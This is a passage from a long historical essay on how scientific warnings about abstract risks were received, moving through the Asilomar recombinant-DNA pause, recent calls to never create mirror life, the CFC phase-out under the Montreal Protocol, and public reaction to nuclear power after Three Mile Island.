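The weakened hosts were Asilomar's main innovation. Air locks and cabinets keep bacteria in, while a weakened strain is unlikely to survive if it gets out. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory has a 1 in 100 chance of letting a strain escape, and that an ordinary strain has a 1 in 10 chance of establishing itself outside. The chance of both is 1 in 1,000. If a weakened strain has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of establishing itself, the chance of both falls to 1 in 10 million with no change to the building. The statement therefore allowed laboratories to relax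 their physical precautions as safer strains became available. The calculation assumes that the two barriers fail independently, but a laboratory careless enough to let bacteria escape might also have used the wrong strain. Berg and colleagues insisted that researchers test weakened hosts rigorously before relying on them.

### Guidelines, a city council and the relaxation

NIH's advisory committee met for the first time the day after Asilomar. On 23 June 1976, NIH (1976) issued guidelines that bound its own laboratories and everyone who received its grants or contracts, and described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and assigned the rest a level of physical containment, from P1 (an ordinary hospital laboratory) to P4 (airtight cabinets with built-in gloves). They also set three levels of biological containment. For the upper levels,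 researchers had to show that their *E. coli* was much less likely to survive outside the laboratory, for instance because it needed nutrients that are scarce in nature, or because sunlight and bile acids killed it.

People outside science then took up the question. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a six-month halt to all P3 and P4 research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board whose members included a former mayor who owned a heating-oil business, a nurse, a social worker and an engineer. According to Talbot, none of them knew anything about recombinant DNA when they started. After more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed in February 1977.

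Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, and more than 100 witnesses testified, but no bill reached the floor of either chamber. Private companies therefore remained free to ignore the NIH guidelines, although many voluntarily submitted their work to the agency.

By then scientists had begun to think the danger was smaller than they had feared. In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the laboratory strain *E. coli* K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. In December 1978 NIH lowered the containment levels for most experiments and exempted some. After that it adjusted the rules about every three months, usually loosening them. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had produced millions of recombinant clones over more than ten years without anyone demonstrating an actual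 hazard.

### Why the warning worked

The first audience was small and already knew the theory. Berg's committee didn't have to explain plasmids or persuade readers that bacteria swap genes, because the readers had learned this from their own work. Those readers only had to accept that nobody could yet rule out the harmful outcomes. The outsiders on the Cambridge board could also follow the argument, but they needed 75 hours of testimony, and few legislators would listen that long to testimony about a hypothetical danger.

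The signatories also stood to lose from the pause, because they were leaders in the research they were asking colleagues to stop. Scientists rarely make such a request, so this warning was stronger evidence of risk than a routine alarm about other people's work.

The request was easy to grant because it was temporary and covered two types of experiment that a biologist could identify before starting. A scientist who doubted the danger could still comply, because waiting some months for a meeting was a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the field. Many of these doubters would probably have refused a request to end genetic engineering.

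Money mattered in two ways. First, American academic biologists depended heavily on a few public agencies for funding, so once NIH had written its guidelines, a university that broke them risked losing its grants. That risk is a better explanation for why the rules lasted than for the moratorium, which began almost two years before NIH issued any rules and depended on reputation and goodwill. Second, few people stood to lose a fortune, since the Asilomar statement could still say that there had been "no practical application" of the technique. By November 1977, when NIH's *The Patenting of Recombinant DNA Research Inventions Developed Under DHEW Support* (1977) appeared, officials were working out who could patent inventions from government-funded research. A few years later, a call for the same pause would have faced companies with products to defend.

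### What critics say about Asilomar

One complaint is that scientists kept the agenda narrow. The organisers invited people who were doing or considering the research and experts who could help assess it, but did not seek official government representatives. Ethics and law shared one of the five subject areas. The historian Susan Wright argued in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists had reduced a political question about genetic engineering to a technical one about containing it in the laboratory. The statement acknowledged that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems in the longer term, but did little to address them. The participants also never discussed a draft section on monitoring compliance.

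In the organisers' defence, the attendees could answer the containment question in four days. If they had also had to settle who should own and control the technology, they might have failed to agree, leaving no rules to replace the moratorium. Other people got a say later. NIH's advisory committee began with 14 scientists and no lay members, but from 1978 at least six of its 25 voting members had to know about fields such as law, ethics or public health. Local safety committees also had to include at least two people from outside the institution. But the scientists had already defined the problem by then, so these changes answer only part of the objection.

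Judging by the record, those who call the whole episode a false alarm are right about the size of the risk, but that doesn't make the pause a mistake. In 1974 there was almost no evidence either way, and a delay of several months was a modest precaution against a disease that might spread and could not be recalled. The Asilomar participants also expected some of their fears to prove exaggerated, and wrote rules that could change. Those rules may have prevented harm in the early years, but this explanation becomes less plausible for later years, when the work expanded under looser rules and still hurt nobody.

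The pause lasted only seven months, and most recombinant DNA work was outside its scope. After Asilomar, stricter containment slowed some experiments for several years, and a few remained off limits, but biologists never had to give up the technique. Their conduct shows that experts will delay risky work because of an abstract argument when they expect to resume it soon. It is much weaker evidence of whether they would abandon something valuable.

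### Mirror life

More recently, some scientists have warned about mirror life and asked biologists never to make it. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of its important sugars are right-handed. In a mirror organism, all of this would be reversed. Nobody has made one, and the first would most likely be a bacterium.

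In December 2024, 38 researchers published a warning about mirror organisms in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had regarded making such organisms as a long-term goal but changed their minds while analysing the risks. They estimated that the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

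Their argument starts from the fact that living things recognise molecules by shape. A mirror bacterium could use fewer nutrients, but the viruses and predators that limit ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it, and the immune systems of people, animals and plants might barely respond to it. Most antibiotics would probably fail too, because they are also left- or right-handed. Mirror-image antibiotics would be far easier to make than a mirror bacterium, but they would work much less well in a patient whose immune system wasn't helping. The researchers wrote, in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research*, that they could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

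Parts of this chain are uncertain. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* reports that British government science advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells. Biologists can study how immune systems react to single mirror molecules, but they cannot observe whether a mirror bacterium would spread unless somebody makes one. In the 1970s, by contrast, NIH could pay for experiments on the hazards of recombinant DNA while containment rules were in force. *Confronting risks of mirror life*, the paper in *Science*, therefore sets no date for a review and says nobody should create mirror bacteria unless convincing evidence emerges that they would be safe.

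The researchers set up the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which asked the National Academies to hold a workshop, much as the Gordon Conference had asked the Academy for a committee in 1973. Other meetings followed in 2025 at the Institut Pasteur in Paris and in Manchester. Two American funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms, according to ECOticias. Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes.

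The warning has since spread well beyond biologists. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks extraordinarily high and recommended a global forum to develop rules. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a precautionary moratorium. An American and a Chinese arms-control organisation jointly stated that mirror organisms "should never be created" (GCBR Organization Updates, 2026). RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* explains the basic science to officials who may come across the idea in a briefing. Berg's committee did not need to explain the basics because its readers were biologists.

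The US government made the firmest commitment so far on 28 July 2026, releasing a policy that bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes biological agents more harmful. ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026) includes the creation of mirror organisms in the ban. The policy takes effect in mid-November, according to Infection Control Today (2026). Like the NIH guidelines of 1976, it works through public funding, and the CITI Program cautions against reading it as a ban on all privately funded research. No binding international prohibition exists.

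The warning about mirror life followed much of the earlier pattern. Scientists close to the research issued it before anyone was harmed, they asked for one specific thing, and funders responded before legislators did. It also reached governments and international bodies sooner than one might expect for a danger at least ten years away. But promises not to make mirror bacteria require little sacrifice at present, because nobody knows how to make them and the bacteria themselves have no obvious use. In 1974, by contrast, several laboratories were already planning experiments with recombinant DNA, and some had to change their plans.

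A ban would sacrifice more useful work if it also covered the steps that lead to a mirror organism. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one right-handed amino acid, and mirror molecules are attractive as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Ting Zhu, who works on mirror-image molecules, asked in *Nature* in September 2025 whether such research should stop, and scientists still disagree about where to draw the line. Meanwhile, related technologies are improving. In 2026, researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, built from non-living components, that copied its own genome and divided for a few generations. It was not a mirror cell, but similar methods might eventually help someone build one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests starting with a code of conduct and voluntary commitments not to create mirror bacteria, then moving towards government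 regulation of the key technologies. Such regulation would limit work that researchers and companies already find useful.

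## CFCs and the ozone layer: a profitable product phased out

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were much harder to give up than mirror bacteria. When two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, people around the world were already using them in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. Governments agreed in 1987 to halve their use, and in 1990 to end it. The chemists' theory had achieved more than people usually recognize. The usual explanation is that governments acted because scientists had found a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which would make CFCs a good example of a visible harm prompting action after a theory had failed to.

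### How CFCs destroy ozone

An ozone molecule has three oxygen atoms (O₃), one more than ordinary oxygen (O₂). Most ozone is in the stratosphere, roughly 10 to 50 kilometres up, where it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that damages DNA and can cause skin cancer. There is so little ozone that, at ground-level pressure, the whole layer would be about three millimetres thick.

Manufacturers adopted CFCs in the 1930s because older refrigerants such as ammonia were poisonous or flammable. CFCs are neither, and they react with almost nothing, which turned out to be the problem. Rain and chemical reactions remove most gases from the lower atmosphere, but CFCs last long enough for air currents to carry them into the stratosphere. Strong ultraviolet light there breaks off a chlorine atom. For CFC-12, a common refrigerant, the reaction is

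CF₂Cl₂ + ultraviolet light → CF₂Cl + Cl.

The free chlorine atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Adding the two steps and cancelling what appears on both sides leaves O₃ + O → 2 O₂. The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so it is a catalyst. A single atom can destroy up to 100,000 ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound and eventually leaves the stratosphere. This is why a few parts of chlorine per billion parts of air can matter.

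Richard Benedick, a former chief American negotiator on ozone, describes the discovery in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005). In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, who were studying emissions from NASA's rockets, worked out that chlorine could destroy ozone for decades, but they knew of little chlorine in the stratosphere. A year later Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland realised that CFCs would release chlorine there. Nobody had measured any loss of ozone, so their warning rested on an abstract model of the risk, and the chemical industry attacked it as unproven.

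### Spray cans and a stalled decade

World production of CFCs grew from about 150,000 metric tons in 1960 to more than 800,000 in 1974, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (2019). By the 1980s, billions of dollars of investment and hundreds of thousands of jobs depended on CFCs and halons, related chemicals that firefighters and aircraft crews used to put out fires.

In a 2001 address to the American Physical Society, Benedick said that millions of Americans stopped buying CFC sprays between 1976 and 1978, and that the market collapsed before any regulation. News coverage had connected the theory to the spray cans in people's bathrooms, and switching to a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant cost shoppers almost nothing. An abstract argument led people to act without an identified victim or measured ozone loss, but only on the use of CFCs that was easiest to give up.

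In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the stratosphere and endanger public health, so the agency didn't have to show that harm had occurred. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in nearly all spray cans.

Progress then stopped for several years. The ban had removed the use that most people associated with the problem, while demand for CFCs in refrigeration, plastic foam and electronics kept growing. The danger also seemed to be shrinking. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that about 16 per cent of ozone would eventually be lost. It lowered the estimate to 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984. There were good scientific reasons for each revision, but officials saw that the estimates kept changing and that nobody had yet detected a loss.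 The European Community, whose largest producers included Britain's ICI and France's Atochem, opposed limits. In March 1985 twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but did not limit CFCs.

### The Antarctic finding and the Montreal Protocol

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40 per cent lower in early spring than it had been in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish such an extreme result. Benedick says that satellites had missed the loss because their computers rejected readings so far below the predictions, although a NASA group had drawn experimental maps of the decline by late 1984.

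The cycle that Molina and Rowland had described could not explain the finding, because it needs loose oxygen atoms, which are scarce at the height where the ozone was disappearing. The explanation involves clouds. In the dark Antarctic winter, the stratosphere becomes cold enough for icy clouds to form, and reactions on the cloud particles release chlorine from stable compounds. When sunlight returns in spring, it splits the chlorine into atoms that attack ozone. The resulting ClO molecules react with each other instead of with loose oxygen:

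ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + light → 2 Cl + O₂.

Together with two rounds of the ordinary cycle's first step, this turns two ozone molecules into three oxygen molecules and frees both chlorine atoms. Existing models left out reactions on clouds. Chlorine over Antarctica had also risen from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 without visible effect before ozone suddenly began to collapse. In 1986 and 1987, other explanations, including natural changes in air circulation, were still plausible.

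Formal negotiations began in December 1986. One of the main disputes was whether to cap production, as the Europeans wanted, or consumption, which the Americans defined as production plus imports minus exports. Europe exported about 40 per cent of its output. Suppose its factories made 100 tons and sold 40 abroad. Under a production cap of 60 tons, they could stop exporting and still supply every customer at home, while foreign customers, whose own factories were also capped, went short. Robert Reinstein, a US trade official, told ADST, an archive of American diplomats' oral histories, that he and a friend from the European Commission settled on limiting both over dinner and too much beer. Neither had authority to propose this, so they asked a Swedish delegate to.

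Some officials in the Reagan administration tried to weaken the American position in 1987, partly by suggesting that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed them, and Reagan himself reaffirmed his support for strong controls. On 16 September about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which Reagan called a "model of cooperation", according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

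The treaty required industrialised countries to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of three halons. Developing countries had ten more years. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Reinstein explains that CFC-free refrigerators cost more to make, so a country outside the treaty could have undersold member countries. All countries eventually joined, and members never had to impose the trade restrictions.

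### How the limits became a ban

In Colorado Public Radio's *30 Years Ago, The Ozone Hole Wasn’t The Political Football That Climate Change Is Today* (2017), David Fahey, a co-chair of the treaty's scientific panel, compares the 1987 agreement to a brake pedal that would only make the crash slightly slower. A calculation with rounded, illustrative numbers shows why. If the atmosphere contains 10 million tons of a CFC and 1 per cent breaks down each year, it loses 100,000 tons. If factories and old refrigerators release 400,000 tons a year, the total grows by 300,000. Halving emissions to 200,000 tons still leaves it growing by 100,000. Emissions would have to fall by three-quarters just to stop the growth.

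Two weeks after the Montreal Protocol was signed, scientists on an Antarctic expedition announced finding high levels of reactive chlorine where ozone was disappearing. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs and halons were responsible for the Antarctic ozone hole. It also found small but significant ozone losses between 1969 and 1986 over North America, Europe and other populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Stabilising chlorine at its existing level would have made the Antarctic loss permanent, so governments tightened the protocol.

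| Date | Evidence at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1978 | A theory, with no measured loss | US ban on CFCs in most spray cans |
| March 1985 | The same theory, with falling estimates of future loss | Vienna Convention, with no limits |
| September 1987 | Unexplained spring losses over Antarctica | Montreal Protocol: use to fall by half |
| June 1990 | Proof that CFCs cause the hole, and losses over the northern hemisphere | London amendment: phase-out by 2000 |
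| November 1992 | Further losses, including in summer | Copenhagen: phase-out by January 1996 |

The dates for phase-outs apply to industrialised countries. Developing countries, which received money from a new international fund, had until 2010.

World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 80,000 in 2006 and 23,000 in 2016, a drop of about 98 per cent, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had risen again, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because the old CFCs are still breaking down. Scientists expect it to return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica. In *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer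 on the Path to Recovery*, Rockström, González and Zaelke (2025) describe the ozone layer as the only planetary system that people have endangered and then begun to restore.

Cass Sunstein reports in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) that the EPA expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. On those figures, signing was worthwhile if the theory that CFCs destroy ozone had even a 0.6 per cent chance of being right. The benefits depend on the value economists assign to deaths many decades away, but they would still exceed the costs if the EPA had overstated them a hundredfold. The EPA also estimated that the United States would gain over $1 trillion by acting alone, so the country had less reason than usual to wait for others.

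The International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD, 2021) credits the ozone treaties with preventing 63 million cases of cataracts. It also says the Montreal Protocol delayed the growth of human influence on the climate by 7 to 12 years, because CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Both estimates come from models that compare the real world with one in which CFC use kept growing, so they are less certain than the fall in CFC production.

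### Whether the hole produced the treaty

The timing seems to support the common story. Governments rejected limits on CFCs in March 1985, learned about the ozone hole in May, and agreed to limits 28 months later. *The ozone story*, an article comparing CFCs with climate change, states that only the discovery and the evidence that followed ended the stalemate. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* also says the discovery spurred the treaty, and Reinstein calls it one of the big events that affected the talks.

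Benedick, however, says that most scientists treated the hole as an anomaly during the negotiations, because it didn't fit the models and might have had a natural cause. The American delegation therefore based its case on predictions of gradual, worldwide loss. This was also good tactics, because if the delegates had relied on the hole and scientists had then traced it to natural winds, opponents could have dismissed the whole argument for controls. Edward Parson, a policy scholar, studied the records of the talks and found them consistent with the claim that negotiators did not consider the hole.

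Other causes predated the discovery. The United States had supported international limits since 1983. In March 1985, governments meeting in Vienna agreed to resume negotiations on controls and to aim for a result within two years. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had sued the EPA in 1984 to make it regulate CFCs under the 1977 law. The lawsuit gave American companies reason to expect new rules even without an international agreement.

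But the negotiators knew about the hole. The New York Times printed a satellite map of it in November 1985, and television stations later showed animations. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who chaired the international assessment of ozone, showed pictures of it to delegates in Montreal. One delegate compared this to a trial in which the judge strikes a remark from the record after the jury has heard it. The pictures were persuasive partly because of how NASA made them. Its scientists turned 140,000 daily measurements into maps with a few bright colours, so that a region of thinner ozone, invisible to the naked eye, looked like a hole with a sharp edge.

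Benedick's account shows that the ozone hole was not the official reason for the treaty, but it can't show that the hole had no influence. The hole probably made delay harder to defend and may have led to a stronger agreement. There is little evidence that no treaty would have been possible without it, given how much was already under way. There is much better evidence that the hole affected later decisions, because governments moved from a 50 per cent cut to a complete phase-out once scientists had explained it and found ozone losses elsewhere.

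### DuPont and the substitutes

DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, broke with the rest of the industry in 1986 by supporting international limits on the growth of emissions. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, notes that many observers suspected DuPont of trying to create a market for new chemicals in which it would have a head start. The company had spent some $70 million on substitutes in the late 1970s and revived that research in 1986. Its rival ICI had no substitutes ready, so a limit threatened ICI more.

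DuPont also had reason to want rules that applied to everyone. American manufacturers had already lost most of the spray-can market, while Europeans were still using CFCs as propellants and could make the easiest cuts first. An American law alone would have left DuPont's foreign rivals free to expand. In 1987 the company told Congress, in testimony quoted by The Oxford Scientist, that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Because DuPont supported a treaty, this looks like an objection to the United States acting alone as much as a denial of the danger.

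Commercial advantage doesn't fully explain DuPont's decision, however. In 1987, many uses of CFCs had no good substitute, and DuPont supported limits on growth, not a ban. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it had promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. In February 1988, three senators asked it to keep that promise. It refused early in March, then announced on 24 March, nine days after the panel published its findings on the northern hemisphere, that it would phase out production. New scientific evidence is the most obvious explanation for the quick reversal. CFCs also brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to lose them.

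Once producers knew that the market for CFCs would shrink, they quickly invested in substitutes. DuPont spent over $30 million on them in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1988 the industry did not expect to make one important refrigerant, HFC-134a, on a commercial scale before 1993, but a year later DuPont said it would start by the end of 1990. Some customers found their own solutions. AT&T and a small Florida company developed a cleaner for circuit boards from citrus fruit, and IBM and Motorola redesigned processes to work without CFCs. Benedick says the total cost was much lower than predicted.

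Some of the substitutes caused their own problems. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) still damage ozone, though much less than CFCs do, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) don't damage ozone but do warm the climate. Falkner writes that officials and companies largely ignored early warnings that these chemicals might need regulation too. Governments later agreed to phase out HCFCs and, in 2016, to cut HFCs. Companies had been willing to give up CFCs partly because they could sell substitutes, which gave them an interest in protecting those substitutes.

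### Ungar's comparison with global warming

Concern about climate change spread from scientists to the public much more slowly. Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet. According to *The Public and Climate* (Weart, 2018), science journalists gradually told educated readers that warming might come in the distant future, and a wider public became concerned in the early 1970s, when droughts suggested that people were already damaging the climate. Experts then made the warning less clear by disagreeing about whether pollution would warm or cool the Earth.

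The sociologist Sheldon Ungar compared public reactions to ozone loss and climate change in *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000). Most people know little atmospheric chemistry, so he asked what else could help them understand each problem. The ozone layer resembled the protective shields in science fiction films and video games. A hole in a shield lets dangerous rays through, and the rays cause skin cancer, which people already feared. Ungar argued that this made the danger seem immediate and relevant to everyday choices such as whether to sunbathe. Global warming had no equally simple image. Carbon dioxide comes from almost every part of the economy, warming appears as a change in averages, and a slightly warmer day may be pleasant.

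Susan Solomon, who helped explain the Antarctic ozone hole, makes a similar point about cancer in Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*. The shield image made the danger easy to remember, but it didn't show how ozone loss or global warming works, and it also misled people. In *What Do People Know about Global Climate Change?* (1994), Ann Bostrom, Granger Morgan and colleagues found that many Americans confused the two problems, for instance by thinking the ozone hole caused global warming.

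Ungar's comparison explains public concern better than it explains the treaty. Between 1985 and 1987, ozone received much less coverage than the Challenger explosion or the Chernobyl accident, so public alarm was probably not the main pressure on negotiators. CFCs were also easier to phase out than fossil fuels, because a few companies made most of them and chemists could replace them one use at a time. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, so governments would have found global warming harder to act on even if it had had an image as good as the shield.

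*The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (Ungar, 1992) argues that scientists' claims about climate change attracted little public attention until the American drought and heat of summer 1988, and that people became less receptive as the drama faded. Benedick adds that some campaigners exaggerated the immediate danger that summer and lost credibility when the following summers were more normal. The ozone hole, by contrast, returned every spring, and each new measurement supported the case for tighter rules.

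### Climate change and personal experience

*The psychological distance of climate change is overestimated* (van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews the research and finds little evidence that climate change still feels too remote to worry about. Opinion polls show that most people think it is happening now and close to home. People who see it as more distant don't necessarily do less about it, and making it seem closer doesn't reliably lead them to do more. Most of the public has already noticed the warning and believes it, so a campaign that only tells people the danger is near repeats what they know. The remaining steps are to give climate change priority over other concerns and to act on it.

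Living through extreme weather doesn't seem to close that gap either. Gärtner and Schoen (2021), in *Experiencing Climate Change*, combined repeated surveys of up to 18,010 German voters between 2016 and 2019 with records from 514 weather stations. Unusual or extreme local weather had no lasting effect on whether people saw climate change as a political problem or which policies they preferred, even among those the researchers thought most likely to be affected. In US surveys, support for climate policies rose slightly after extreme weather, but the increase disappeared within a month.

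How people explain extreme weather may affect their support for climate policies more than whether they experience it. *Extreme weather event attribution predicts climate policy support across the world* (Cologna, Meiler and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 71,922 people in 68 countries. Exposure to most kinds of extreme weather did not predict support for climate policies, but people who blamed climate change for extreme weather were more supportive. The link may not be causal, because people who already favour climate policies may be quicker to blame climate change for a flood. Still, it suggests why a disaster alone often fails to persuade people. A flooded street looks much the same whatever caused it, so residents who don't already accept climate change can blame bad luck or blocked drains.

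## Nuclear power: accidents, fear and cost

After a reactor accident, nobody doubts which technology is to blame, whereas a flooded street has many possible causes. On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg in Pennsylvania. The accident probably killed no one. American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, which is evidence against the common belief that the accident ended the growth of nuclear power in the United States. If that belief is right, one vivid event held back a valuable technology while doing very little measured harm. Germany is a better example of the effect of fear, because it closed working reactors after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan.

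### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

People feared nuclear power before Three Mile Island. In the late 1970s Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, put nuclear power first, above smoking and motor vehicles. Risk experts put it twentieth.

When Slovic's group asked the students and League members how many Americans each of 30 activities would kill in a normal year, they gave nuclear power the lowest figure. They feared a disaster that had not happened. In further ratings they described the risk as involuntary, uncontrollable, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. The public had accepted an abstract model of risk without a concrete case, perhaps because the atomic bomb had already shown them what a nuclear disaster could look like.

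*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) reported a larger study of 81 hazards and 18 qualities. Many of the ratings rose and fell together. People usually considered uncontrollable hazards catastrophic too, for instance. Factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping such ratings, reduced the 18 qualities to two main dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers lack of control, fatal consequences, the potential to kill many people at once, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. Unfamiliarity covers dangers that are new, invisible, slow to appear or poorly understood by science. Bicycles scored low on both, microwave ovens seemed unfamiliar but not dreadful, and reactor accidents scored high on both. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

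Slovic also argued that accidents have signal value, meaning that people react to what an accident implies about the future as well as to the harm it does. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) contrasts a train wreck with a small accident at a reactor or a recombinant-DNA laboratory. The wreck may kill many people but cause little stir beyond their families, because people understand trains. The small accident may suggest that nobody understands or controls the technology and that worse will follow.

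That inference can be reasonable. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, published a study estimating that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. The annual counts in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* imply that American reactors had accumulated about 540 years of operation by the end of 1978. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one meltdown in that time was

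1 − e^(−540/20,000) ≈ 2.7%.

If the true rate had been one in 1,000, the chance would have been about 42 per cent. A meltdown so early was about 16 times as likely at that rate as at the official one, so people had good reason to trust the official estimate less. But the study had also predicted that most meltdowns would harm few people, and the accident supported that prediction.

### How the alarm spread

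The accident began when pumps that supplied water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but its fuel kept giving off heat. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, so cooling water escaped. A misleading indicator made the operators think the valve had closed. They believed the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building kept in nearly all the radioactivity. The NRC estimated that the two million people living nearby received an average dose about one-sixth that of a chest X-ray.

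Kasperson and his colleagues wanted to explain how so little physical harm could have such large effects. In their framework, news of a hazard passes through scientists, officials, journalists, campaigners and friends, who each strengthen some parts of the message and weaken others. People and institutions then respond, and their responses have further effects that spread like ripples in a pond. Four features of the information make amplification more likely: its volume, disagreement among experts, its drama, and the symbols it calls to mind.

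Three Mile Island had all four. Reporters covered it heavily. Experts disagreed in public about a bubble of hydrogen in the reactor, and one report warned that it could explode within two days and blow the top off the vessel. There was too little oxygen for an explosion, but about 140,000 people left the area. Nuclear power already reminded people of mushroom clouds, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown, had opened twelve days before the accident.

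The Three Mile Island accident had effects far beyond Pennsylvania. Kasperson and colleagues describe how it devastated the utility that owned the plant, brought stricter regulation and increased opposition to nuclear power. Operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, although stopping and starting are the riskiest phases of operation. People can also worry too little about well-documented dangers, and the same article gives indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples.

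The framework describes reactions better than it predicts them. Once we know how the public reacted, we can call a strong reaction amplification and a weak one attenuation. Kasperson and his co-authors acknowledged that they had no full theory, and that only time would show whether one could predict which hazards would cause an outcry. They also denied that there is a "true" risk for society to distort, which makes it hard to say what baseline amplified concern exceeds. *Social amplification of risk*, a later analysis of 128 hazard events, concluded that these social processes substantially shape an accident's impacts. Records of reactor orders help to show whether they also stopped Americans from building reactors.

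### Orders and cancellations

The Energy Information Administration counted every commercial reactor that American utilities and government agencies ordered from 1953 to 2003.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Operable reactors at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 27 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 63 |
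| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 67 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 71 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 75 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1983–2003 | 0 | 23 | 104 in 2003 |

Reactor orders fell by 90 per cent between 1973 and 1975. In the four years before the Three Mile Island accident, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37. Of the 124 cancellations in the whole period, 53 came before 1979, too early for the accident to have caused them. *Three Mile Island* (Hultman and Koomey, 2013) gives a similar share, about 40 per cent.

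It is harder to tell how many of the later cancellations the accident caused. Utilities cancelled about nine reactors a year from 1975 to 1978 and about twelve a year from 1979 to 1982, so the accident may have added some, but cancellations were already common. Utilities also continued to finish reactors they had begun. The number of operable reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990, and their output more than doubled.

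Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue the opposite. They claim that the accident halted the growth of the American fleet and stifled innovation, and that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. They start from an official goal of 1,000 reactors by 2000, but utilities had given up on anything near that number well before 1979, so the accident can't account for the whole shortfall. It may still have made it harder for utilities to start building again later.

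### Why utilities stopped ordering

Slowing demand for electricity is the simplest explanation. Demand grew by 7 per cent a year from about 1960 to the early 1970s, according to a review by Jonathan Koomey and Nathan Hultman, but by only about 3 per cent a year after the oil shock of 1973. A utility needed about ten years to plan and build a reactor. In that time, demand roughly doubles at 7 per cent growth but rises by only a third at 3 per cent. Utilities like to have 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at the busiest hour of the year. By 1975 they had 35 per cent more, and the surplus stayed at 30 per cent or above until at least 1984.

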